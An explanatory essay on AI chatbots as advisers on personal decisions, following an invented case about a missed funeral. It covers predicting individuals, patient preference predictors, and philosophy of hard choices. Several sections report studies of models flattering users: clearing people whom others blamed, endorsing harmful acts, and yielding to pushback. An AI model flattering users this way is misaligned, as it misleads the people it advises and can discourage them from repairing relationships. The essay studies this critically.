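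*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked support offline. Maya still has Tom. The chatbot may bring her closer to both him and Lena if it helps her work out what to say to Lena. But she could end up lonelier, however well it understands her, if she talks to it every evening instead of ringing either of them.

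## Predicting what a particular person would choose

Maya might ask her chatbot what is likely to happen next. It could have learned from thousands of accounts of missed funerals what people in her position usually do. If 70% of them ring the friend within a month, then 70% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that Maya will ring Lena. But the chatbot would make the same guess for everyone in her position, so it couldn't identify the 30% who won't ring. The figure is even less useful for judging whether ringing would be good for her, because people often do what is bad for them.

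### Simulations of real people

Language models are fairly good at predicting how groups of people will respond. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which now reports results with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five published experiments. To simulate someone, the researchers gave the model that person's interview and survey answers, except the answer they wanted to predict, and told it to respond as that person would.

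The five experiments tested, for example, how perceived intent affects blame. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have large effects and which would have small ones, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments is a very small sample. The simulations also typically overestimated the size of the effects about fivefold.

Predicting individuals was harder. The researchers compared several ways of predicting each person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family:

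| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

The bottom row is a sensible benchmark, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which is less impressive than it sounds because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, without any knowledge of the individual.

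The model could predict much of what people said about their attitudes, but the interviews and surveys didn't help it predict their choices in the games, such as how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were wrong by 0.29 on average, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people came too close to maximising their earnings.

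A *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person, using data about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the range of possible answers. The twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

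The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, or about 4% of the variation between people. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.23, from a different setting of GPT-4.1.

Park and colleagues' better results may be partly due to the newer model, but their questions were probably easier too. They predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, and participants had directly answered about one in ten of the questions in their interviews. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, which is closer to asking whether Maya would forgive a missed funeral. Peng and colleagues' twins were also less accurate when one answer would make a person look good,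 and they seemed to favour that answer. A twin of Maya might therefore predict that she would forgive Lena sooner than she actually would.

Training models specifically on human behaviour may help. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a language model whose training and test data together include 1.4 million human decisions, and reports that it predicts individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general models. That figure is the best result from the developers' own tests. It is also relative, so a score that rose from 0.50 to 0.64 would be a 28% improvement and still leave many errors.

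### What two people will make of each other

Maya's choice also depends on how she and Lena get on, which may not be predictable from facts about each of them separately. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel studied a similar problem with speed-dating in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). Two samples of students, one of 163 and one of 187, answered questionnaires about more than a hundred traits and preferences. Each student then had four-minute dates with about twelve people of the opposite sex and rated how much they desired each one.

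The researchers split each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + how much this person likes dates in general + how much dates in general like the partner + what is left.

Suppose the average rating is 5, Ben usually gives 1 point more than average, and Laura usually receives half a point more. We would expect Ben to give Laura 6.5. If he gives her 8, the remaining 1.5 is his particular desire for her.

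Joel and colleagues used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and can find complicated interactions between traits. The method accounted for about 5% to 18% of the variation in how much people liked their dates in general, and 18% to 27% of the variation in how much their dates liked them. It accounted for almost none of the particular desire, which was the largest of the three sources of variation, and most versions did slightly worse than predicting the average for every pair.

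The method did better with ratings people made after the date, such as how much chemistry they felt, accounting for 16% to 29% of particular desire. This is hardly a forecast, because feeling chemistry with someone is so close to desiring them. But it shows that the method could have found a strong pattern in the earlier questionnaires if there had been one.

The study predates current language models, which might find clues in people's writing that a questionnaire misses. Joel and colleagues also thought much larger samples might reveal many tiny effects. Their participants were strangers, whereas Maya and Lena can draw on twenty years of friendship. A file on each woman's personality would leave out that history.

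### Missing facts and events that haven't happened

Predicting what will happen to someone is often even harder. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, mostly from the child's birth to age nine.

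The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Lifespans may be even less predictable from basic social data. The best algorithm in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* had an R² of 0.013.

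Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide such errors into two parts. Let X be the data about a person, Y the outcome, f(X) the prediction, and m(X) the average outcome for everyone with the same data. Then, on average,

(Y − f(X))² = (Y − m(X))² + (f(X) − m(X))².

They call the first part on the right irreducible error and the second learning error. For example, suppose ringing a friend counts as 1 and not ringing as 0, and 70% of the people whose data match Maya's will ring. If the model predicts 0.5 for all of them, the learning error is (0.5 − 0.7)², or 0.04, and the irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A better model, or data on more people, could remove the 0.04, but the 0.21 would remain until someone collected different facts about each person.

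To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had been far from the best prediction. One girl, Lola, averaged 3.75 out of 4 instead of the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had helped her get into a better school, but the survey didn't ask about these people, though it could have. A boy called Charles averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games, something no survey at age nine could have recorded.

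Both cases count as irreducible error, although better questions would have reduced the error for Lola. Explaining a surprising grade afterwards is much easier than predicting it, so the interviews suggest causes but can't show how much each contributed. Adding questions also means a model needs far more cases to learn from, because with thousands of facts about each family, hardly any two families are alike.

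Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, estimated how much of the error comes from chance. In a 2024 contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The best model based on a survey found 66% of those who did, and 91% of the people it picked out went on to have a child. These two shares combine into a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.76 here. With official records on the whole population, the best score was 0.59, and a fine-tuned language model reached 0.57. (Births were less common in that group, which lowers F1, but the model based on records did no better when the researchers compared the two on the same people.)

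The researchers then simulated a population in which they knew everyone's age, partnership and intentions, and left only the biology of conception and pregnancy, and contraceptive failure, to chance. Even with that information, a model could reach only about 0.86 to 0.94 for a group like the one in the survey. A newer language model might get closer to this limit than the 2024 models did, but it couldn't predict the month in which a couple will conceive.

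The most useful information was whether people said they intended to have a child. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries didn't beat it. Someone predicting whether Maya will ring Lena should probably start by asking Maya whether she intends to.

### When a choice changes the person who makes it

Someone deciding whether to have a child couldn't settle the question with even a perfect forecast of births. A forecast of how satisfied she would be if she had one might be more useful, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this may not settle it either. Paul thinks a person can't know what having a child is like for her until she has one, and that the experience may also change what she cares about.

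Suppose a machine could tell a woman exactly how well each life would go by the preferences she has now and by those she would have later. In this invented example, having a child changes her preferences and staying childless doesn't:

| | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 3 | 9 |
| Stays childless | 6 | 6 |

She would be more satisfied as a parent (9) than childless (6), but judged by what matters to her now, staying childless would be better. Every cell of the forecast is correct, but the forecast doesn't determine which column she should use. Later satisfaction can't always be the deciding standard, because by that standard Maya should take a drug that made her perfectly content without friends.

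Part of Paul's argument has a fairly easy answer. Someone who can't imagine parenthood can still learn from other parents or from data, much as she can learn that an operation is painful without having had it. The change in preferences is harder to deal with. The best reply is probably the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that a rational person can give weight to both her present and her future preferences. If her present preferences get a weight of w and her later ones get 1 − w, having a child scores

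3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

That is more than 6 whenever w is below one half. She can therefore choose rationally, and good forecasts help her do so. But she still has to decide what w should be, and she can't work that out from data on other parents. The right w may also depend on how the change comes about, since most people would give more weight to preferences they acquire by raising a child than to those they acquire from a drug. The calculation also assumes that the numbers in the two columns measure the same thing, which philosophers dispute. Paul suggests that the woman ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

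Ending a friendship rarely changes someone as much as having a child, so the argument is weaker in Maya's case. But people get used to many things, so even if a chatbot correctly predicted that she would feel fine without Lena in two years, she could still think their friendship was worth saving.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Suppose Maya's mother has a severe stroke and can't communicate, and her doctors need to know whether she would want a feeding tube. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people leave no instructions for such a case, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises. In many countries, the doctors would ask Maya for a *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what her mother would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*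 separates this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer.

Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they were right about 68% of the time in hypothetical situations. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that relatives are no more reliable than chance. That seems too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, but relatives may do no better than someone who always guesses the most common choice. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

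In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* that would use such regularities. Researchers would ask many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler thought the predictor would predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

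Critics object that such a system would base the mother's treatment on facts like her age or race instead of her own values. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on what the patient has written, such as her emails or social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this version in favour of another AI tool, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences as well as relatives do.

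The available evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo and Metaxas, 2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build imitations of that person. The imitations failed the test, though they did much better when the judges were strangers to the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped the model copy the volunteer's style in everyday chat, but methods that looked up old messages or stored memories did better on opinions and preferences. A study of one volunteer is limited evidence. Still, a model fine-tuned on the mother's emails might sound like her to a doctor who never met her, yet wrongly predict her choice about the feeding tube.

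Park and colleagues' results suggest that a long interview would be a better source. But anyone who has two hours to interview the mother while she is well could ask her directly about feeding tubes. Even her own answer might go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which limits how well either relatives or machines can predict what a patient would choose.

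A different objection would apply even to a very accurate predictor. A prediction that the mother would refuse the tube isn't the same as her refusing it. If she woke up and asked for the tube, her doctors would have to follow her request instead of the prediction.

Defenders of predictors can reply that Maya's mother hasn't woken up, so nobody can ask her to decide. Maya's answer would also be a guess, and if respecting her mother means doing what she would have wanted, the doctors should use the better guess. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the objection favours relatives, but it assumes that the patient would care only about accuracy. She might have wanted Maya to decide, even if Maya made more mistakes, or she might have wanted to spare Maya the burden. She could have said so in advance, or even authorised a predictor. Without such instructions, it seems reasonable to give Maya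 the prediction as evidence and let her decide.

The reply also works only because the mother can't decide. Maya can decide for herself whether to ring Lena, so she doesn't need a prediction to replace her decision. If the chatbot told her there was a 90% chance that she would ring, she would still have to work out whether she had a good reason to.

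## Advice from language models on personal and moral questions

Maya could ask the chatbot for advice on whether she has a good reason to ring Lena. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, while nearly 80% of conversations were about writing, finding information or practical guidance. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users, so even 1.9% is a very large number of messages.

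In conversations where users asked Claude what to do in their own lives, Anthropic found that health (27%) and careers (26%) came up more often than relationships (12%) or money (11%). Relationship advice made up about 0.7% of all Claude conversations. Surveys give much higher figures because they count people rather than conversations. In one that Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite, nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. Someone who uses an AI every day but has asked it about a relationship only once would be included in that figure, even though the question is a tiny share of their conversations.

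Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's sample mentioned having looked for support from friends, professionals or other sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Some people told Claude they were using it because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

### Advice that readers rate highly

Readers like models' advice. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which a philosopher answers readers' moral questions. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared models with the top-voted replies on Reddit. GPT-4o's advice scored higher for quality, but it came across as more sycophantic.

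Advice can be rated highly and still be wrong, because raters see only a letter and a reply. They never hear from the other people in the letter or find out what happened next. When they call a reply "correct", they mean roughly that they agree with it and find it well argued. They may judge it that way because it is clear, considerate and close to common opinion. Those are good qualities in advice, but training on human ratings also produces them, so more human ratings are a poor independent check on whether the advice is right.

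Researchers can find mistakes in a model's moral advice without knowing the right answers, by asking the same question in different words. If the advice reverses when nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. This test works even if moral questions have no answer key and the judgement of thoughtful people is the best evidence anyone has.

For their 2025 paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models and representative samples of Americans the same moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did when breaking a moral rule would have led to a better outcome. Most of them leaned towards answering "no", whichever option "no" stood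 for. The biases towards inaction and towards "no" appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The researchers traced these two biases to the extra training that turns models into chatbots by comparing models with and without it.

If Maya asks a model with this bias towards "no", "Should I end the friendship?", the bias would push its answer towards keeping Lena as a friend. If she asks, "Should I stay friends with Lena?", it would push the answer towards ending the friendship. A longer answer might hide the bias or correct it, and developers have since replaced the models that Cheung and her colleagues tested. Current chatbots may have a weaker or different bias, but Maya couldn't detect it from a single answer.

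### How often models take the user's side

The best-documented bias in personal advice is sycophancy. To measure it where no fact settles the matter, Cheng, Yu and colleagues borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others. An adviser can protect someone's face by approving of her, or by avoiding any direct challenge or instruction. The researchers built a test called ELEPHANT around such behaviour and compared models' replies with human ones. These were the average rates for eight models from 2024 and 2025 on open-ended personal questions:

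| The reply… | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| reassures the user without criticism | 76 | 22 |
| hedges or suggests instead of advising directly | 87 | 20 |
| suggests ways of coping that leave the situation as it is | 53 | 17 |
| accepts the assumptions in the question | 90 | 60 |

In one example, someone asks how to stop overthinking when friends don't text back. A human adviser kindly tells them to remember all the times they couldn't answer a message themselves, and to assume their friends are in the same position. GPT-4o replies, also kindly, that their anxiety is completely understandable and that they are not alone, but it doesn't mention the friends.

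These comparisons don't prove that the models were wrong. Most of the human replies came from Reddit, where blunt answers do well, and a grieving person may need reassurance more than criticism. Cheng, Yu and colleagues don't treat the human answers as the correct ones either.

In a stricter test, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 11 models to judge 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum in which readers had blamed the person posting. On average, the models cleared that person in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

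The researchers also used two other sets of messages. When messages asked for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. When messages described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because 49 is the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't mean a percentage increase for the forum posts, because the forum sided with none of those narrators and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Outside the forum posts, the rates also exclude replies that took no clear stance, and a typical model took one on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. So models side with users far more often than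 people do when they take a clear stance, but on general advice questions they usually don't take one.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. Forum readers had blamed the narrator in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant saw a reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum readers.

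In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as the opposite for the rest.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic version than with the critical one.

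| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

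The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but a full point on a seven-point scale is a large shift for one short conversation. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much, so a warning label probably wouldn't help Maya much. Participants also called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and the more objective they thought an adviser was, the more its flattery affected them.

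The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral version. They compared a sycophantic model with a critical one, so part of the gap may come from the critical model lowering people's confidence. This matters most for the real conflicts, where nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the critical model was pushing them to apologise for no reason. The experiments show that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge their own quarrels, but they don't show that the sycophantic group judged less accurately.

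The paper's title also claims that sycophancy "promotes dependence". Participants who had talked to the sycophantic model were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, but a preference expressed after one conversation is weak evidence of dependence. The researchers didn't follow participants up, so we don't know how many of them later made the apologies they had intended or decided against.

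### Training on approval and hearing one side

Participants in these experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. This supports the explanation that models learn to flatter users because they are trained on people's ratings. The collections of preferred answers that Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined also suggested this. Raters and people seeking advice both tend to prefer flattery, so a developer who simply gives users what they rate highly will make the problem worse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the public complained that it was too sycophantic.

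Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than others, which approval doesn't explain. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on Claude's conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of those in which users sought guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic notes that users pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. It also found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

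Those figures can't account for much of the difference. If pushback had the same effect in every subject, relationship conversations would have a sycophancy rate of about 0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9, or 11%. Something else must explain most of the remaining 14 points. Pushback may be harder to resist when the subject is a partner or a friend, but Anthropic's other explanation, that Claude hears only one side, is probably at least as important. Anthropic describes Claude agreeing that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on the user's account. Questions about mortgages rarely involve an absent person whose account would change the answer.

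Klem and Peters tested this directly with their retold quarrels, and chatbots often cleared both narrators. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did this less often. But Klem and Peters found the highest rate in a later DeepSeek model. Although the two studies' methods weren't identical, a newer model isn't necessarily fairer.

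Maya's choice of words can have a similar effect to changing the narrator. She might write:

"My so-called best friend couldn't even be bothered to come to my dad's funeral. Should I cut her off?"

Or she might write:

"My oldest friend missed my dad's funeral and has been quiet since. I don't know why. Should I end the friendship?"

Maya knows the same facts in both cases. But in the first message she has already assumed an answer to the hardest question, which is why Lena stayed away. A model that accepts that assumption will give advice about a friend who couldn't be bothered, and "yes" is a reasonable answer about a friend like that. The second message leaves the reason open, so a reply is more likely to suggest finding out. If Maya then objects that Lena has always been selfish, she adds the kind of pressure under which Claude agreed more often.

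Maya can also run a rough version of Klem and Peters's test herself. She could write the story as Lena might tell it, give it to the chatbot in a new conversation, and see whether it clears Lena too. She would learn little about Lena from the second verdict, because she would have to invent Lena's reasons, but she could use it to judge how far to trust the first.

Developers can reduce the problem somewhat. Anthropic trained newer models on invented scenarios that included these kinds of pressure, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It tested the models by having them continue, from the middle, real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. But if some of the conversations were chosen because Opus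 4.6 had been sycophantic in them, the comparison favours Opus 4.7. Claude also did the grading, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

Sycophantic advice matters more if people follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 2,302 participants chosen to represent the British population. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned participants to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Those assigned to discuss a personal problem could choose health, careers or relationships as the topic. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

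Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. People also followed advice with serious or irreversible consequences about as often as trivial advice. When the model had personal information about the user, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

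But 59.5% of the people who had only talked about their hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Following it could presumably mean something as minor as trying a new walking route. It also doesn't mean that the advice changed what someone did. If the chatbot tells Maya to talk to Lena and she was already going to, she can truthfully report that she followed its advice. The only evidence was participants' own reports, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. However, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is one sign that it had some real influence.

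The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood and anxiety into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Any extra benefit to well-being from advice on a personal problem, compared with a conversation about hobbies, is very small.

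That result is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title, which ends "but it does not improve their well-being". Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how the advice compares with having no chatbot or talking to a friend. General well-being after three weeks may also be the wrong measure. If Maya rings Lena and they begin a slow, painful reconciliation, the advice may have been excellent even if her mood is worse. The trial tested one conversation with one model, and a filter blocked the few replies it classed as harmful, so the results don't show what months of unfiltered advice would do.

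The closest later study is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third's had no information about the user beyond that day's conversation. The trial isn't a replication, because everyone in it used a chatbot for advice and the researchers didn't test whether the advice improved general well-being.

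Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to take the model's advice and felt closer to it. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. They also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose model had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file on the user seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. This explanation is a guess. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it's hard to know whether the chatbots caused the decline. Spending five days thinking about difficult relationships might also make people warier of others.

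After the first day, both groups with personalised models were less willing to take the advice than the third group. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them too early, but the model with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge in a footnote that the difference may come from the instructions they gave the personalised models.

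### Developers' rules and the problem of evasion

OpenAI has a rule that its models should not make what it calls high-stakes personal decisions for users, such as whether to leave a partner. It wants the models to ask questions and go through the pros and cons instead. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI also tells them not to flatter users and compares a good assistant to a firm sounding board.

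In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, a user could rely on Claude to check a contract without learning contract law, but might be unhappy to discover that they no longer decided anything about their friends without it. Anthropic says good guidance should be honest as well as preserve autonomy, and the constitution discourages deliberate vagueness.

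Honesty can conflict with respect for a user's autonomy. In one question from Cheng, Yu and colleagues, a user's boyfriend has been lying and, it seems, stealing the user's medication. The human reply is "End it." GPT-4o suggests open communication and professional help. A reply like GPT-4o's is close to what OpenAI's rule calls for, because it leaves the decision to the user. ELEPHANT counts it as sycophantic, because it avoids saying something unwelcome that the user may need to hear.

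Refusing to give a verdict doesn't guarantee neutrality either. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues tried out neutral replies for their experiments, they found that people often read them as approval. If Maya asks whether to cut Lena off and gets a balanced list of considerations, she may conclude that doing so is reasonable. The chatbot will then have influenced her decision without giving a reason she could examine or reject.

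The argument for the rule is that a stranger on Reddit who writes "End it" has, like the chatbot, heard only one side. A chatbot that copied this confidence would give the same kind of verdict to millions of people, many of whom would follow it. So a chatbot can be too definite as well as too evasive, and a single rule for all personal decisions will give bad results in some cases. If a user describes being hit, a reply that weighs the pros and cons of staying would be a serious failure. This account is also one-sided, but wrongly advising someone to get to safety does far less harm than wrongly advising them to stay.

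Maya's case is different because the missing fact is easy to get and could reverse the answer. The chatbot can still be direct with her. It can tell her that her message doesn't show why Lena stayed away, that Lena might have been ill or might not have cared, and that it would be a mistake to end a twenty-year friendship before asking. Maya might not like this advice, but her account supports it. A list of pros and cons would be less useful to her and no more respectful.

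Much of the case for OpenAI's rule therefore depends on what a chatbot usually doesn't know. If Maya and Lena both told the same chatbot their side, it would have far better grounds for a verdict. The only remaining argument for the rule would then be that the decision is Maya's.

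## Hard choices and why it can matter who decides

Suppose a chatbot had heard both women's accounts and judged quarrels as well as any human. Maya might still have a reason to decide for herself if there were no correct answer for the chatbot to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many of the choices people agonise over are like this, and that more information wouldn't make them easy.

### The small-improvement argument

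Say Tom's daughter Ruby is choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design. Law pays better, design would make more use of her imagination, and after much thought neither seems better for her overall. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, tests such conclusions by improving one option slightly. Applied to Ruby, the argument runs:

1. Law is neither better nor worse for Ruby than design.
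2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law at the original salary.
3. Law with the higher salary is still not better than design.
4. If law and design were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than design.
5. Therefore law is not better than design, not worse, and not equally good.

The third premise is easy to believe. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) imagines someone torn between music and accounting. An extra $500 a year from accounting would hardly settle the choice.

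A sceptic could say that design may be slightly better and Ruby just can't tell. Chang answers with a choice that ignorance doesn't easily explain. Someone tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Then she tries the pie with whipped cream, which she likes more than plain pie but not more than the sorbet. All that matters is how they taste to her now, so she isn't missing any facts. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, she can add more until she is sure the pie has improved.

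This works well for desserts. For careers, Chang claims only that people can sometimes be practically certain that neither option is better, in the way they can be practically certain that they switched off the kitchen lights. There is more room for doubt with careers because Ruby can't try both first, and either might change what she wants, as parenthood can.

If the argument is right, no single score per option can represent Ruby's choice. Suppose a program gives design 70. Law must also score 70, because a higher or lower score would make it better or worse than design. If the higher salary then raises law to 70.1, the program ranks law above design, which contradicts the third premise. Other numbers don't help, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

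### Parity

The argument so far rules out some relations between law and design but doesn't show which one holds. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks people can compare them, and that they stand in a fourth relation, *parity*. Options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but badly developed, the other because it is solid but unoriginal. They are in the same "neighbourhood" of quality, but a marker wouldn't call them interchangeable. A hard choice, in Chang's sense, is a choice between options on a par.

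She rejects incomparability mainly because people choose careers for reasons. If law and design couldn't be compared at all, she argues, Ruby's choice would fall outside reason. Joseph Raz, who defends incomparability, thinks a choice can be rational without a comparison. He seems to have a point, because Ruby has a good reason to choose design: she would find it fulfilling. It isn't obvious why she also needs to compare it with law. The case that the usual rankings leave a gap is therefore stronger than the case that parity fills it.

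### Coins, commitments and machines

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang applies the idea to machines that make decisions for people. She writes that tossing a coin is always permissible when we are uncertain which option is better, when the options are incomparable, or when a vague concept leaves the answer indeterminate. When options are on a par, she thinks their merits never permit a coin toss, though someone might still toss one for another reason, such as saving time. A machine that forces a ranking or picks at random therefore mishandles the choice, and should instead identify the options as on a par and ask a person. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports a talk in which she presented parity as a fourth possible output, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good".

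The person then settles the matter by *commitment*. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts such as the salary, from will-based reasons, which people create by committing to something. If Ruby commits to a life of making things, she gains a new reason to choose design and may then have most reason to choose it. Somebody else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to choose law. Commitment creates reasons only within limits set by the given ones, so nobody can will herself a reason to murder. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) doubt that robots could create reasons in this way.

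Chang's claim about coins is harder to accept than the small-improvement argument. Kangyu Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equally good. By Chang's account, choosing a dessert or a toaster can be hard in the same sense as choosing a career, yet tossing a coin for dessert seems harmless. Perhaps a coin seems wrong for Ruby's career because so much is at stake. That would also explain why few parents would happily toss a coin between two treatments for a sick child, even if the doctors had no idea which was better, although Chang's rule would allow it.

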